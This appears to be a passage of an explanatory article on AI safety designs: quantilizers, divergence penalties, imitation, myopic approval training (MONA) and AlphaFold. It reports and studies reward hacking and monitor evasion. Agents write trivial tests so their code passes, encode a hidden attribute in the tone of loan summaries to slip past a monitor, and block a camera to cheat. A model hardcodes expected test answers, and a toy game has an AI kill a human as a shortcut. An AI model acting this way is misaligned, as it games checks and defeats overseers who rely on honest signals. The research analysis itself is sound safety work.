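Quantilal control applies the idea to an agent that moves through a sequence of states, on the assumption that hidden costs add up. Let σ be a trusted policy with an average hidden cost of at most k, and let Z(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later time counting for less. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

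$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - k \max_{s} \frac{Z_{\pi}(s)}{Z_{\sigma}(s)}$$

where R is the proxy reward. The largest ratio plays the part of 1/q. If a trusted robot spends 0.1 per cent of its time near a ledge and the new policy would spend 2 per cent of its time there, the ratio is at least 20, and with k = 0.01 the agent gives up at least 0.2 points of reward. A computer can find the best policy efficiently when it knows how the world responds to each action.

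The murderous shortcut game, a toy model, shows how badly a long task can go when one harmful act makes all the later steps easier. An AI has to place N bricks in a row to build a tower while a human stands by. At each step it can place a normal brick, place a wobbly brick, do nothing, or press a button that kills the human and also places a normal brick. Safety training has reduced the probability of pressing the button to 10⁻²⁰ per step, while each kind of brick has a probability of a quarter. The model then keeps only the attempts that succeed, as a quantilizer with a very small q would.

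If wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, killing the human hardly helps, so it stays unlikely until the tower has about 10²⁰ bricks. In the other version, the human is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, either kind of brick will do, which doubles the number of ways to succeed at every remaining step. The odds that a finished tower of N bricks involved a murder are about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2ᴺ. A murder becomes more likely than not at 65 bricks, and its probability is above 99 per cent at 75. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce the probability of pressing the button to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

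This doesn't contradict the theorem. Only about one attempt in 10⁴² finishes a 75-brick tower, so q has to be about that small and the bound is far above 1. The game leaves out human oversight and everything else that influences which plans a real AI considers, so its numbers are not estimates of risk. The game does show that people can't judge safety on a long task from how rare a harmful act is on a short one.

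### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games where the proxy reward differed from the real goal. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the highest-scoring fraction of a set of human games. Carey compared them with an imitator, which learned from all the human games, and an optimiser, which learned to maximise the proxy reward by trial and error.

| Game | Real goal | Proxy reward | What the optimiser did | Quantilizers against imitation |
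|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 901 human games | Get a car out of a valley to the finish quickly | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, 3,835 human games | Keep a one-legged robot up and moving forward | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball, 380 human games | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | The score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

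The quantilizers beat the optimiser in all three games. Carey wrote in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the optimiser, because imitation won in two of the three games.

The results also did not follow the theory. The quantilizer has a guarantee only in pinball, the one game in which hidden effects can only be harmful, and it lost to imitation there. It did best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee. Carey notes that the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximated one from a sample of human games. Sample size may matter a lot, since the top 1 per cent of the pinball games is about four games, against 38 for Hopper. The guarantee is also a minimum, so it didn't imply that the quantilizer would win.

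The games are small, and Carey ran each quantilizer only five times. The results are decent evidence that limiting optimisation prevents the crudest exploits, but weak evidence that a quantilizer is worth the extra effort over imitation.

### Quantilizers made from generative models

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a sensible person might do, so a real quantilizer would need to learn its base distribution. A very accurate predictor trained on one person would be nearly certain what she would do next, and the quantilizer would have almost nothing to choose from. A language model avoids this because it learns from many people. Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to prompt a model for the plan of a good person who wants to accomplish a task, sample many answers and return the best.

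With a single sample, this system is no more capable than a randomly chosen good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Designers can ask for an extremely capable person or sample more answers, but either way the resulting plans are less likely under the distribution they trusted. The model might produce the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of her life, but it might also produce a technology with terrible side effects, or write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

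In the earlier example, a 0.001-quantilizer succeeds in one attempt with a catastrophe risk of up to one in a million. An imitator that made 1,000 attempts, each with a one-in-a-billion risk, would also average one success, with the same total risk. In the worst case, the quantilizer saves time but is no safer. Imitators can make 1,000 attempts only if failures are harmless and somebody can recognise a success. A quantilizer also needs a way to recognise success, so it needs a good proxy.

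Jermyn also objects that this much sampling is expensive. Sampling n answers and keeping the best makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Ten bits of selection take about 1,000 samples, 20 bits about a million and 30 bits about a billion. Developers would probably get better results for the same money by training a bigger model.

In the comments, one reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a model of human behaviour, not safer than generative models. This is meant to hold when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The reader was more worried that the training distribution might not be safe to begin with. Developers could train a new model on the filtered answers, and it would then produce answers of that quality without the repeated sampling.

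A second reader suggested feeding the model's best outputs back into its training data, so that what it produced as "pretty good biology" gradually improved and nobody had to ask for a superhuman biologist. Jermyn wasn't reassured, because a continuous path might lead from an average person to a dangerous AI.

Jermyn's argument supports the first premise of the safety-capability dilemma, that usefulness and harm rise together. It doesn't show that the harm becomes unacceptable before the system becomes useful enough. That depends on the ratio of successes to catastrophes in the base distribution, which Jermyn doesn't estimate in the post.

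### Limiting the average divergence

The tag page *Quantilization*, on the forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers of language models commonly use a related limit. They first train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it score well with a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements. To stop the system from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they penalise it for moving away from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

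$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where β is the base model and π the new policy. It averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become, and its unit is the nat.

A quantilizer limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the base model for every action, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average. Suppose the base model takes a harmful action one time in a billion, and the new policy takes it one time in a hundred. The action is now 10 million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have q = 0.86 and could make the action at most 1.16 times as likely.

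Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this gap can be fatal when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then has a base probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average reward, with the divergence of 0.15 nats just calculated. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, and be no more useful than the base model.

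If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the true value increases without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for a policy that accepts only answers above a high threshold, which resembles a quantilizer with a very small q. With heavy-tailed errors, the accepted answers end up no better than average as the threshold rises.

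Kwa and colleagues also examined two publicly available reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-generated texts and a search for texts with unusually high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that produced the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would have diverged from the base policy by more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors are probably related to true quality, in which case light tails are not enough.

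Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

$$D_{\alpha}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

This becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher values of α penalize large ratios more heavily, and as α goes to infinity the measure depends only on the largest ratio. The best policy under a Rényi limit drops every answer whose reward r is below some threshold t and multiplies the base probability of each remaining answer by an amount proportional to (r − t)^{1/(α−1)}. As α goes to infinity, the exponent shrinks to zero, so all the remaining answers get the same multiplier and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

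Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the reward can rise, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The limit applies to the proxy reward, so it prevents the runaway scores that Kwa and colleagues describe but doesn't guarantee good answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on a reward they had made heavy-tailed by raising it to powers of up to ten, then judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and later collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. Rényi penalties with higher values of α reduced the problem. Because the heavy tails were artificial and the judge was another AI, the experiment shows how the two penalties differ but not how often the problem occurs in ordinary training.

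### A trusted policy and a model of one

All these limits compare the AI with a model of trusted behaviour, and the model may be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this makes a KL limit unreliable when it matters most. Even if the AI stays close to the model, and the model is close to the people it learned from, the AI can be infinitely far from those people. For example, the model might give a small probability to an action the people never take, because it can't rule that action out. The AI can then take the action as often as the model does.

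Their proof concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every possible explanation of its data and favours simple ones. One explanation of how people behave might be "They act in a certain way", and another "They act in that way until a certain event happens, and from then on they maximise this reward". If the event has never happened, both fit the data perfectly. The second needs a slightly longer description, so the predictor gives it a lower probability but can't rule it out. If the extra description takes 30 bits, an AI can switch to maximising the reward after the event while diverging from the predictor by only roughly 21 nats, however long it then carries on.

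More training data barely helps, because the penalty depends on how simple the event is, and simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after a great deal of driving.

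To test part of the argument, the researchers trained an AI to play a teacher in a text conversation, with Mixtral, an openly available language model, playing the student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it had a fixed KL budget for the conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at half the maximum. The teacher used most of its budget early on, because once both sides had fallen silent, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time.

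Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like the student's with silence, so the model probably overestimated how often people behave this way. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of comparisons. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same budget. The experiment shows that an AI can redirect a predictor towards a simple, inhuman pattern, but it doesn't show an AI seizing control of its reward, which is the danger described in the theory.

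A quantilizer that learned its base distribution would have the same problem. Its cap would still hold, but relative to the model's probabilities instead of people's. If people would never take a certain action and the model assigns it a probability of one in a billion, a 0.001-quantilizer could take it as often as once in a million times.

Cohen and colleagues recommend a more cautious imitator, which considers every plausible explanation of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help, which it does less and less often as it learns. With high probability it never rates an action as likelier than the real demonstrator would, so a KL limit against this imitator is at least as strict as one against the demonstrator.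 But nobody can compute the imitator exactly, or yet has a good approximation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the approach may limit superhuman intelligence, and expect it to lead to decently superhuman performance rather than the best possible.

### The case for pure imitation

Two of the same researchers, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, have also defended imitation without optimisation. They argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction, because it would do roughly what its demonstrators would do, and the demonstrators wouldn't wipe out humanity. This agrees with Carey's theorem, in which imitation is the only strategy whose guarantee still holds when hidden effects are unlimited.

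Both arguments need the imitation to be accurate. The silent teacher example shows what can happen when an optimiser exploits an imitator's small errors. A pure imitator has no optimiser to seek out those errors, so it would make them only as often as its own probabilities imply. This is an advantage of pure imitation, and it also explains why adding a little optimisation can do more harm than the amount suggests.

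Even if an imitator can't be better than the people it copies, as critics usually complain, it can be faster and cheaper, and developers can run many copies at once. Arbital's candidates for a pivotal act include running copies of human researchers at enormous speed, so imitation isn't obviously too weak even by that demanding standard. But many fast, competent researchers could still fail at problems that need an insight none of the people they copy would have had.

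## Myopic agents, which are trained on approval step by step

Myopic training is meant to make an AI more capable than imitation can, without letting it discover its own long-term strategies. After each action, an overseer judges how much the action is likely to help with the rest of the task. The training algorithm reinforces the action according to that approval and the action's immediate result, and ignores results many steps later. If an agent's email wins a contract a month afterwards, the contract doesn't make the agent more likely to send such emails, so the overseer has to recognise a good email when the agent proposes it.

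### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh only has to evaluate the next step, whereas judging Arthur by outcomes would require him to evaluate the whole future. Christiano suggested starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both in parallel, for instance by letting an overseer consult many copies of the agent. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that many weak, short-lived agents could be combined into a strong one that kept their good intentions, since it might be that none of them understood what the whole was doing.

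According to OpenAI's later *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, language models did better at maths when people gave feedback on each step of the reasoning instead of only on the final answer. But feedback on each step does not by itself make training myopic, because ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The agent therefore learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, by whatever means.

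Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut this link in *MONA*, which they published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method's name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

### The two training rules

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At step i the agent is in a situation s_i, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s_i, a). Ordinary training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest total of present and future rewards:

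$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

Here T is the last step, γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less, and 𝔼 averages over everything that might happen. MONA replaces the sum of future rewards with the overseer's opinion:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a) \Big)$$

The immediate reward is r^I. The approval, r^A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

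Agents can learn to act with the future in mind under both ordinary training and MONA. In ordinary training, the agent discovers by trial and error which actions lead to reward later, even if nobody understands why. With MONA the foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has an incentive to learn a long-term strategy only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

This matters because of reward hacks, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single step, such as flattering a user who then gives a good rating. Others need two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor now so that it can cheat later.

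Farquhar and colleagues analyse an agent's incentives using a diagram of what influences what. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing, and that thing can affect the score the training maximises. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this is true of every later situation and reward until the task ends. With MONA it is true only of the current step, because no later reward enters the score. An agent may know how to disable the sensor, but its training never rewards it for doing so.

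The result is about incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees good behaviour. An agent could take the first step of a hack by accident if that step looked good to the overseer, and it still gains by making its current action look better than it is.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two rules in three environments they designed to make multi-step hacks easy to see. In each comparison, both agents received the same feedback, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

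The first environment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model on short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent first wrote ten tests for a program, and a separate copy of Gemini scored them on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote the program and received a reward for the share of its tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

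After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Calling Python's sorting function would have taken eight more characters and reduced the reward by 0.016 points. Ordinary training credited even that small saving to the test-writing step. The MONA agent got no extra reward at that step for making the tests easy to pass, so it kept writing varied tests and called the sorting function.

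The ordinary agent earned more of the training reward, but the MONA agent did better on a thorough set of tests that neither had seen. Gemini could already solve these problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This makes the setting artificial in an important way.

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed loan applications that the researchers had generated. It first wrote a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality indicated the right decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses did so only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality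 could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and hardly ever set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote a summary that made her finances sound healthy. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it emphasized how little money she had left over. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

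MONA lowered measured accuracy by 30 percentage points, but the agent could have got those decisions right only by using the information it was supposed to ignore. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide that information.

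The third experiment used a 4 × 4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

In this world the researchers varied the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count towards an action. At a horizon of 1 with accurate approval, which is pure MONA, the agent pushed in one box as intended. At longer horizons it learned to block the camera. They also trained neural networks in the same world. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended thing 7.7 per cent of the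 time, while the MONA agent hacked 0 per cent of the time and did the intended thing 99.9 per cent of the time. In another run, a network that began by always blocking the camera learned to stop under MONA.

In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and even encoded their spending limits in their opening bids, but then went back to competing, which the researchers attribute to their training setup. Whatever the cause, the three successful experiments do not show how often multi-step hacks arise in environments that were not designed to demonstrate them.

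### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a test in which a separate copy of Gemini, unchanged by the training, made a decision from the agent's summary. The agent received approval if the decision was right. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to the profitable answer.

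They list ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and approves according to the result.
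5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

An overseer with a better predictor of reward can still approve a reward hack. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

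Heath tried replacing the perfect approval in the camera world with learned approval. He trained one model to predict the probability of the intended behaviour and another to predict the probability of a hack, and used the difference as the reward. His best agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 per cent of the time. He gave it about 1,500 training steps, against roughly a million in the original experiments, so it may have learned too little to do either. This kind of approval also needs examples already labelled as hacks, which MONA was meant to do without. His study is a small pilot by one independent researcher, and how good a learned overseer could be with proper training remains open.

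### The overseer's foresight as a ceiling

The safety-capability dilemma arises for MONA because the agent learns from its overseer's approval. If the overseer is an ordinary person, training gives the agent no incentive to learn long-term strategies that an ordinary person wouldn't see the point of. A longer horizon or approval based on results would make the agent more capable, but would also reinforce hacks that nobody understands. Using a powerful AI as the overseer would raise the question of whether people can trust it.

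Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. They accept that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move, if it found it at all, because a human overseer would have rated it poorly. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is a flawed measure of what people want, a baffling move that scores well could be either brilliant or a reward hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

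In a 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo argued that it makes the supervisor's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give no reward at first and wait for a reply that shows whether the email was good. The algorithm then estimates how much credit the email deserves. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

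Ngo also doubted that approval is safer than reward once approval is good enough to train a capable agent. A supervisor who approves whatever seems likely to lead to more berries will approve of gaining power if that would produce them. A defender of approval replied that the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent try to take over the world. Ngo answered that a supervisor who could notice this during myopic training could also notice it during ordinary training.

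In the same exchange they discussed a compromise in which the supervisor waits for the task to finish, then approves or rejects each action separately. Ngo pointed out that if the agent's first n actions mislead the supervisor into thinking the result is wonderful, the supervisor will approve all n of them. Waiting therefore restores the incentive that myopic training was meant to remove.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes makes the strongest claim about how much capability this approach sacrifices. He discusses a version of the idea that he learned from Karnofsky and now regards as another name for MONA. The AI thinks in isolation, then proposes a step such as sending an email. People audit a small random share of the proposals before they are carried out, and they use each verdict to train only the thinking that produced that proposal. Byrnes agrees that this avoids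 rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed grabs at power. But he thinks the alignment tax, the capability that developers give up for safety, would be very large and possibly infinite, in which case the AI could do nothing significant.

Byrnes compares the myopic agent to someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then send them to heaven or hell based on how good the email looked. A lazy employee still cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, but the myopic agent has no interest in whether the project succeeds. It will take a useful step only if the auditor can pick that step out of a thousand or a million similar proposals.

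In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The idea may be excellent, but the auditor would need to know metallurgy, aerospace engineering and the history of the project to see why. In another, an AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a calculation, and the auditor can't check whether it is really unsure. Byrnes expects the difficulty of judging such requests to handicap the AI in gathering information, which he considers central to getting anything done.

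### A question for the bolt supplier

Some invented numbers show when his objection applies. Suppose an agent designing a wing will earn 10 points if the design passes a laboratory test at the end, and it has three possible next steps:

- It can draw the next part, which earns 1 point now and leaves a 50 per cent chance of passing.
- It can ask the bolt supplier about tempering, which earns nothing now. The answer will show that the bolts are weaker than the agent assumed, and correcting the design will raise the chance of passing to 80 per cent.
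- It can send the laboratory an outdated, easier test standard. This also earns nothing now, but the design will certainly pass, and the wing will be unsafe.

The table shows how each step scores under ordinary training and under MONA with two different overseers. One overseer is an engineer who understands what both emails would do. The other is a generalist who doesn't see why either would matter, and so assumes the chance of passing will stay at 50 per cent.

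| Step | Ordinary training | MONA with the engineer | MONA with the generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the next part | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Ask the supplier | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Send the outdated standard | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Ordinary training leads to the unsafe wing. If the engineer judges each step, the myopic agent asks the supplier and produces the best honest design. If the generalist judges each step, the agent keeps drawing, so it never learns about the bolts, but it doesn't cheat either. The generalist needn't recognise the outdated standard as a trick, because she has no reason to reward the agent for sending it.

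The danger comes from an overseer who can predict that the outdated standard will get the design through the test, but not that it makes the test meaningless. That overseer would give the step 10 points. So the agent can be both useful and safe if an overseer clever enough to see the value of the supplier's answer can also see the harm in the other email. A good engineer could probably see both when the design is a wing. For work that no human understands, Byrnes's worry about the tax and Ngo's worry about safety both seem justified.

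### Replies to the objection

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA does at least as well as a human expert, and may do better, if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would go on to earn by taking over after that step. This is because the agent can always do what the expert would do. A chess teacher who picks moves in seconds would probably choose better ones if she spent an hour on each option, working out how she would fare from there. With MONA, overseers can do this slow work during training, so the agent can benefit from it at every move. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that with ideal approval the agent would be as good as any agent could be, but nobody has an ideal overseer.

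A second reply is that recognising a good step is easier than finding one. The agent can consider thousands of options and explain its choice, while the overseer only has to follow the explanation. Byrnes answers that an AI trained on audits will also learn to make its explanations persuasive, and may resort to disinformation where the auditors can't check. Farquhar and colleagues agree that letting the agent explain itself makes single-step hacks more likely, but they think people can catch these more easily than hacks spread over many steps.

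The defender of approval who debated Ngo also argued that people working with AI assistants, or judging debates between AI systems, could be wiser than the agent they are training, though much slower. The agent could then be superhuman without ever surpassing its overseer, and its speed would make it worth training. Ngo asked how anyone would supervise superhuman Go this way without looking at who wins. Their main disagreement was over whether an overseer can judge a step without predicting its consequences.

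Developers could also begin with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. This approach has some support from the camera world, where the researchers could find a safe range by adjusting the horizon alone. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with large errors there was some horizon at which it performed well and never blocked the camera. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, they could lengthen the horizon further before it began to do so.

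They could find it because they knew what the hack was. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously. A longer horizon also doesn't always help. In a small problem constructed by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a different path and ends up with −91.

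### Goals that approval does not reach

Even if the overseer's approval were perfect, it would shape an agent only through the steps the overseer judges. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to do a lot of thinking within each step, and to learn from it how to plan, find unusual strategies and predict its auditors. He thinks it would probably also acquire some preferences about the further future, because what happens later is related to what auditors expect. These preferences would normally help it pass audits, so training would strengthen them until the AI saw a chance to act on them. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than the danger from training an AI on outcomes. Ngo and his opponent agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks only about the next step.

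Step size matters for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers should make each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. They acknowledge that this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how severe.

### Whether developers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warn that training an AI against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor misses.

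In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post announcing the work, a reader asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, and whether the agent would just learn to please its judges. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. If it clicked on a restaurant's menu instead of the booking page and the overseer carelessly approved, the overseer could correct it at the next click. Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, a small departure from strict MONA.

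The reader also asked why companies hadn't adopted the method if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about companies, but noted that there was little serious reward hacking in January 2025 and that MONA often lowers the measured reward. A company that compares the two methods on the score it trains with will therefore usually find that ordinary training scores higher, even where the MONA agent does the real job better, as in the programming experiment. The company needs a separate, more trustworthy test to see MONA's advantage.

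Reward hacking became harder to ignore the following month, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers. MONA would not have removed the incentive for this trick, because an agent can write the expected answers into its code in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues saw their MONA agent do this in some runs, and only the penalty for long programs kept it from being the best strategy under their final rules.

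## AlphaFold and other narrow superhuman systems

The five designs so far restrict what an AI may say or change, how hard it optimises, or the time horizon of its training. Developers can also build a narrow AI, which they train for only one task or a few related ones. Some narrow systems already do their task far better than people can. The usual example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. People cite it as a counterexample to the safety-capability dilemma because it solved a valuable scientific problem without making plans, talking to anyone or acting in the world.

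### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) appeared, experimenters had worked out about 100,000 structures, but biologists knew billions of protein sequences. Researchers had been trying to calculate the shape from the sequence for more than 50 years.

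AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, so the related sequences contain clues about which ones are close together. A neural network passes information back and forth between a table of these sequences and a table describing how each pair of amino acids is placed in space. It updates each pair using the pairs that form triangles with it, because the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. After 48 rounds, another part of the network starts all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and turns each one separately to form the predicted structure. The network then runs several more times on its own result. It also estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

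DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures determined in laboratories, with a penalty that grew with the distance between the predicted atoms and the real ones. The trained network then predicted the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and DeepMind trained a new network on a mixture of these predictions and the laboratory data. The training never rewarded a prediction for what people did after reading it, so it gave the network no incentive to influence them.

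AlphaFold competed in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4), while the next best method had a median error of 2.8. On the contest's summed scale, AlphaFold scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms. Accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives and for those that get their shape mostly from contact with other proteins.

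AlphaFold is superhuman in a slightly unusual sense, since no person can read a long amino acid sequence and write down thousands of coordinates. Its competitors in the CASP contest were therefore other programs. It mainly replaced laboratory work. The network takes about a minute to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

### What scientists have done with it

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the interview programme Huge Conversations in 2026 that his team had planned the usual service, in which scientists submit a sequence and wait for the answer. During a meeting, he worked out that at ten seconds per protein, and with enough computers, DeepMind could predict the structure of every protein known to science within a year. DeepMind did so and put the results in a free database.

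Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker, whose group had come second at CASP14, for designing new proteins. AlphaFold 2 had more than two million users, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024). By March 2026 the AlphaFold database had over 3.4 million, according to *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, a release from EMBL, the European laboratory that helps run it.

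In *AlphaFold*, a review of the system's first five years, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) give examples of what these users found. One group worked out the structure of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which researchers had failed to do for decades. The review also cites an outside analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may come from the kind of laboratory that adopts new tools early.

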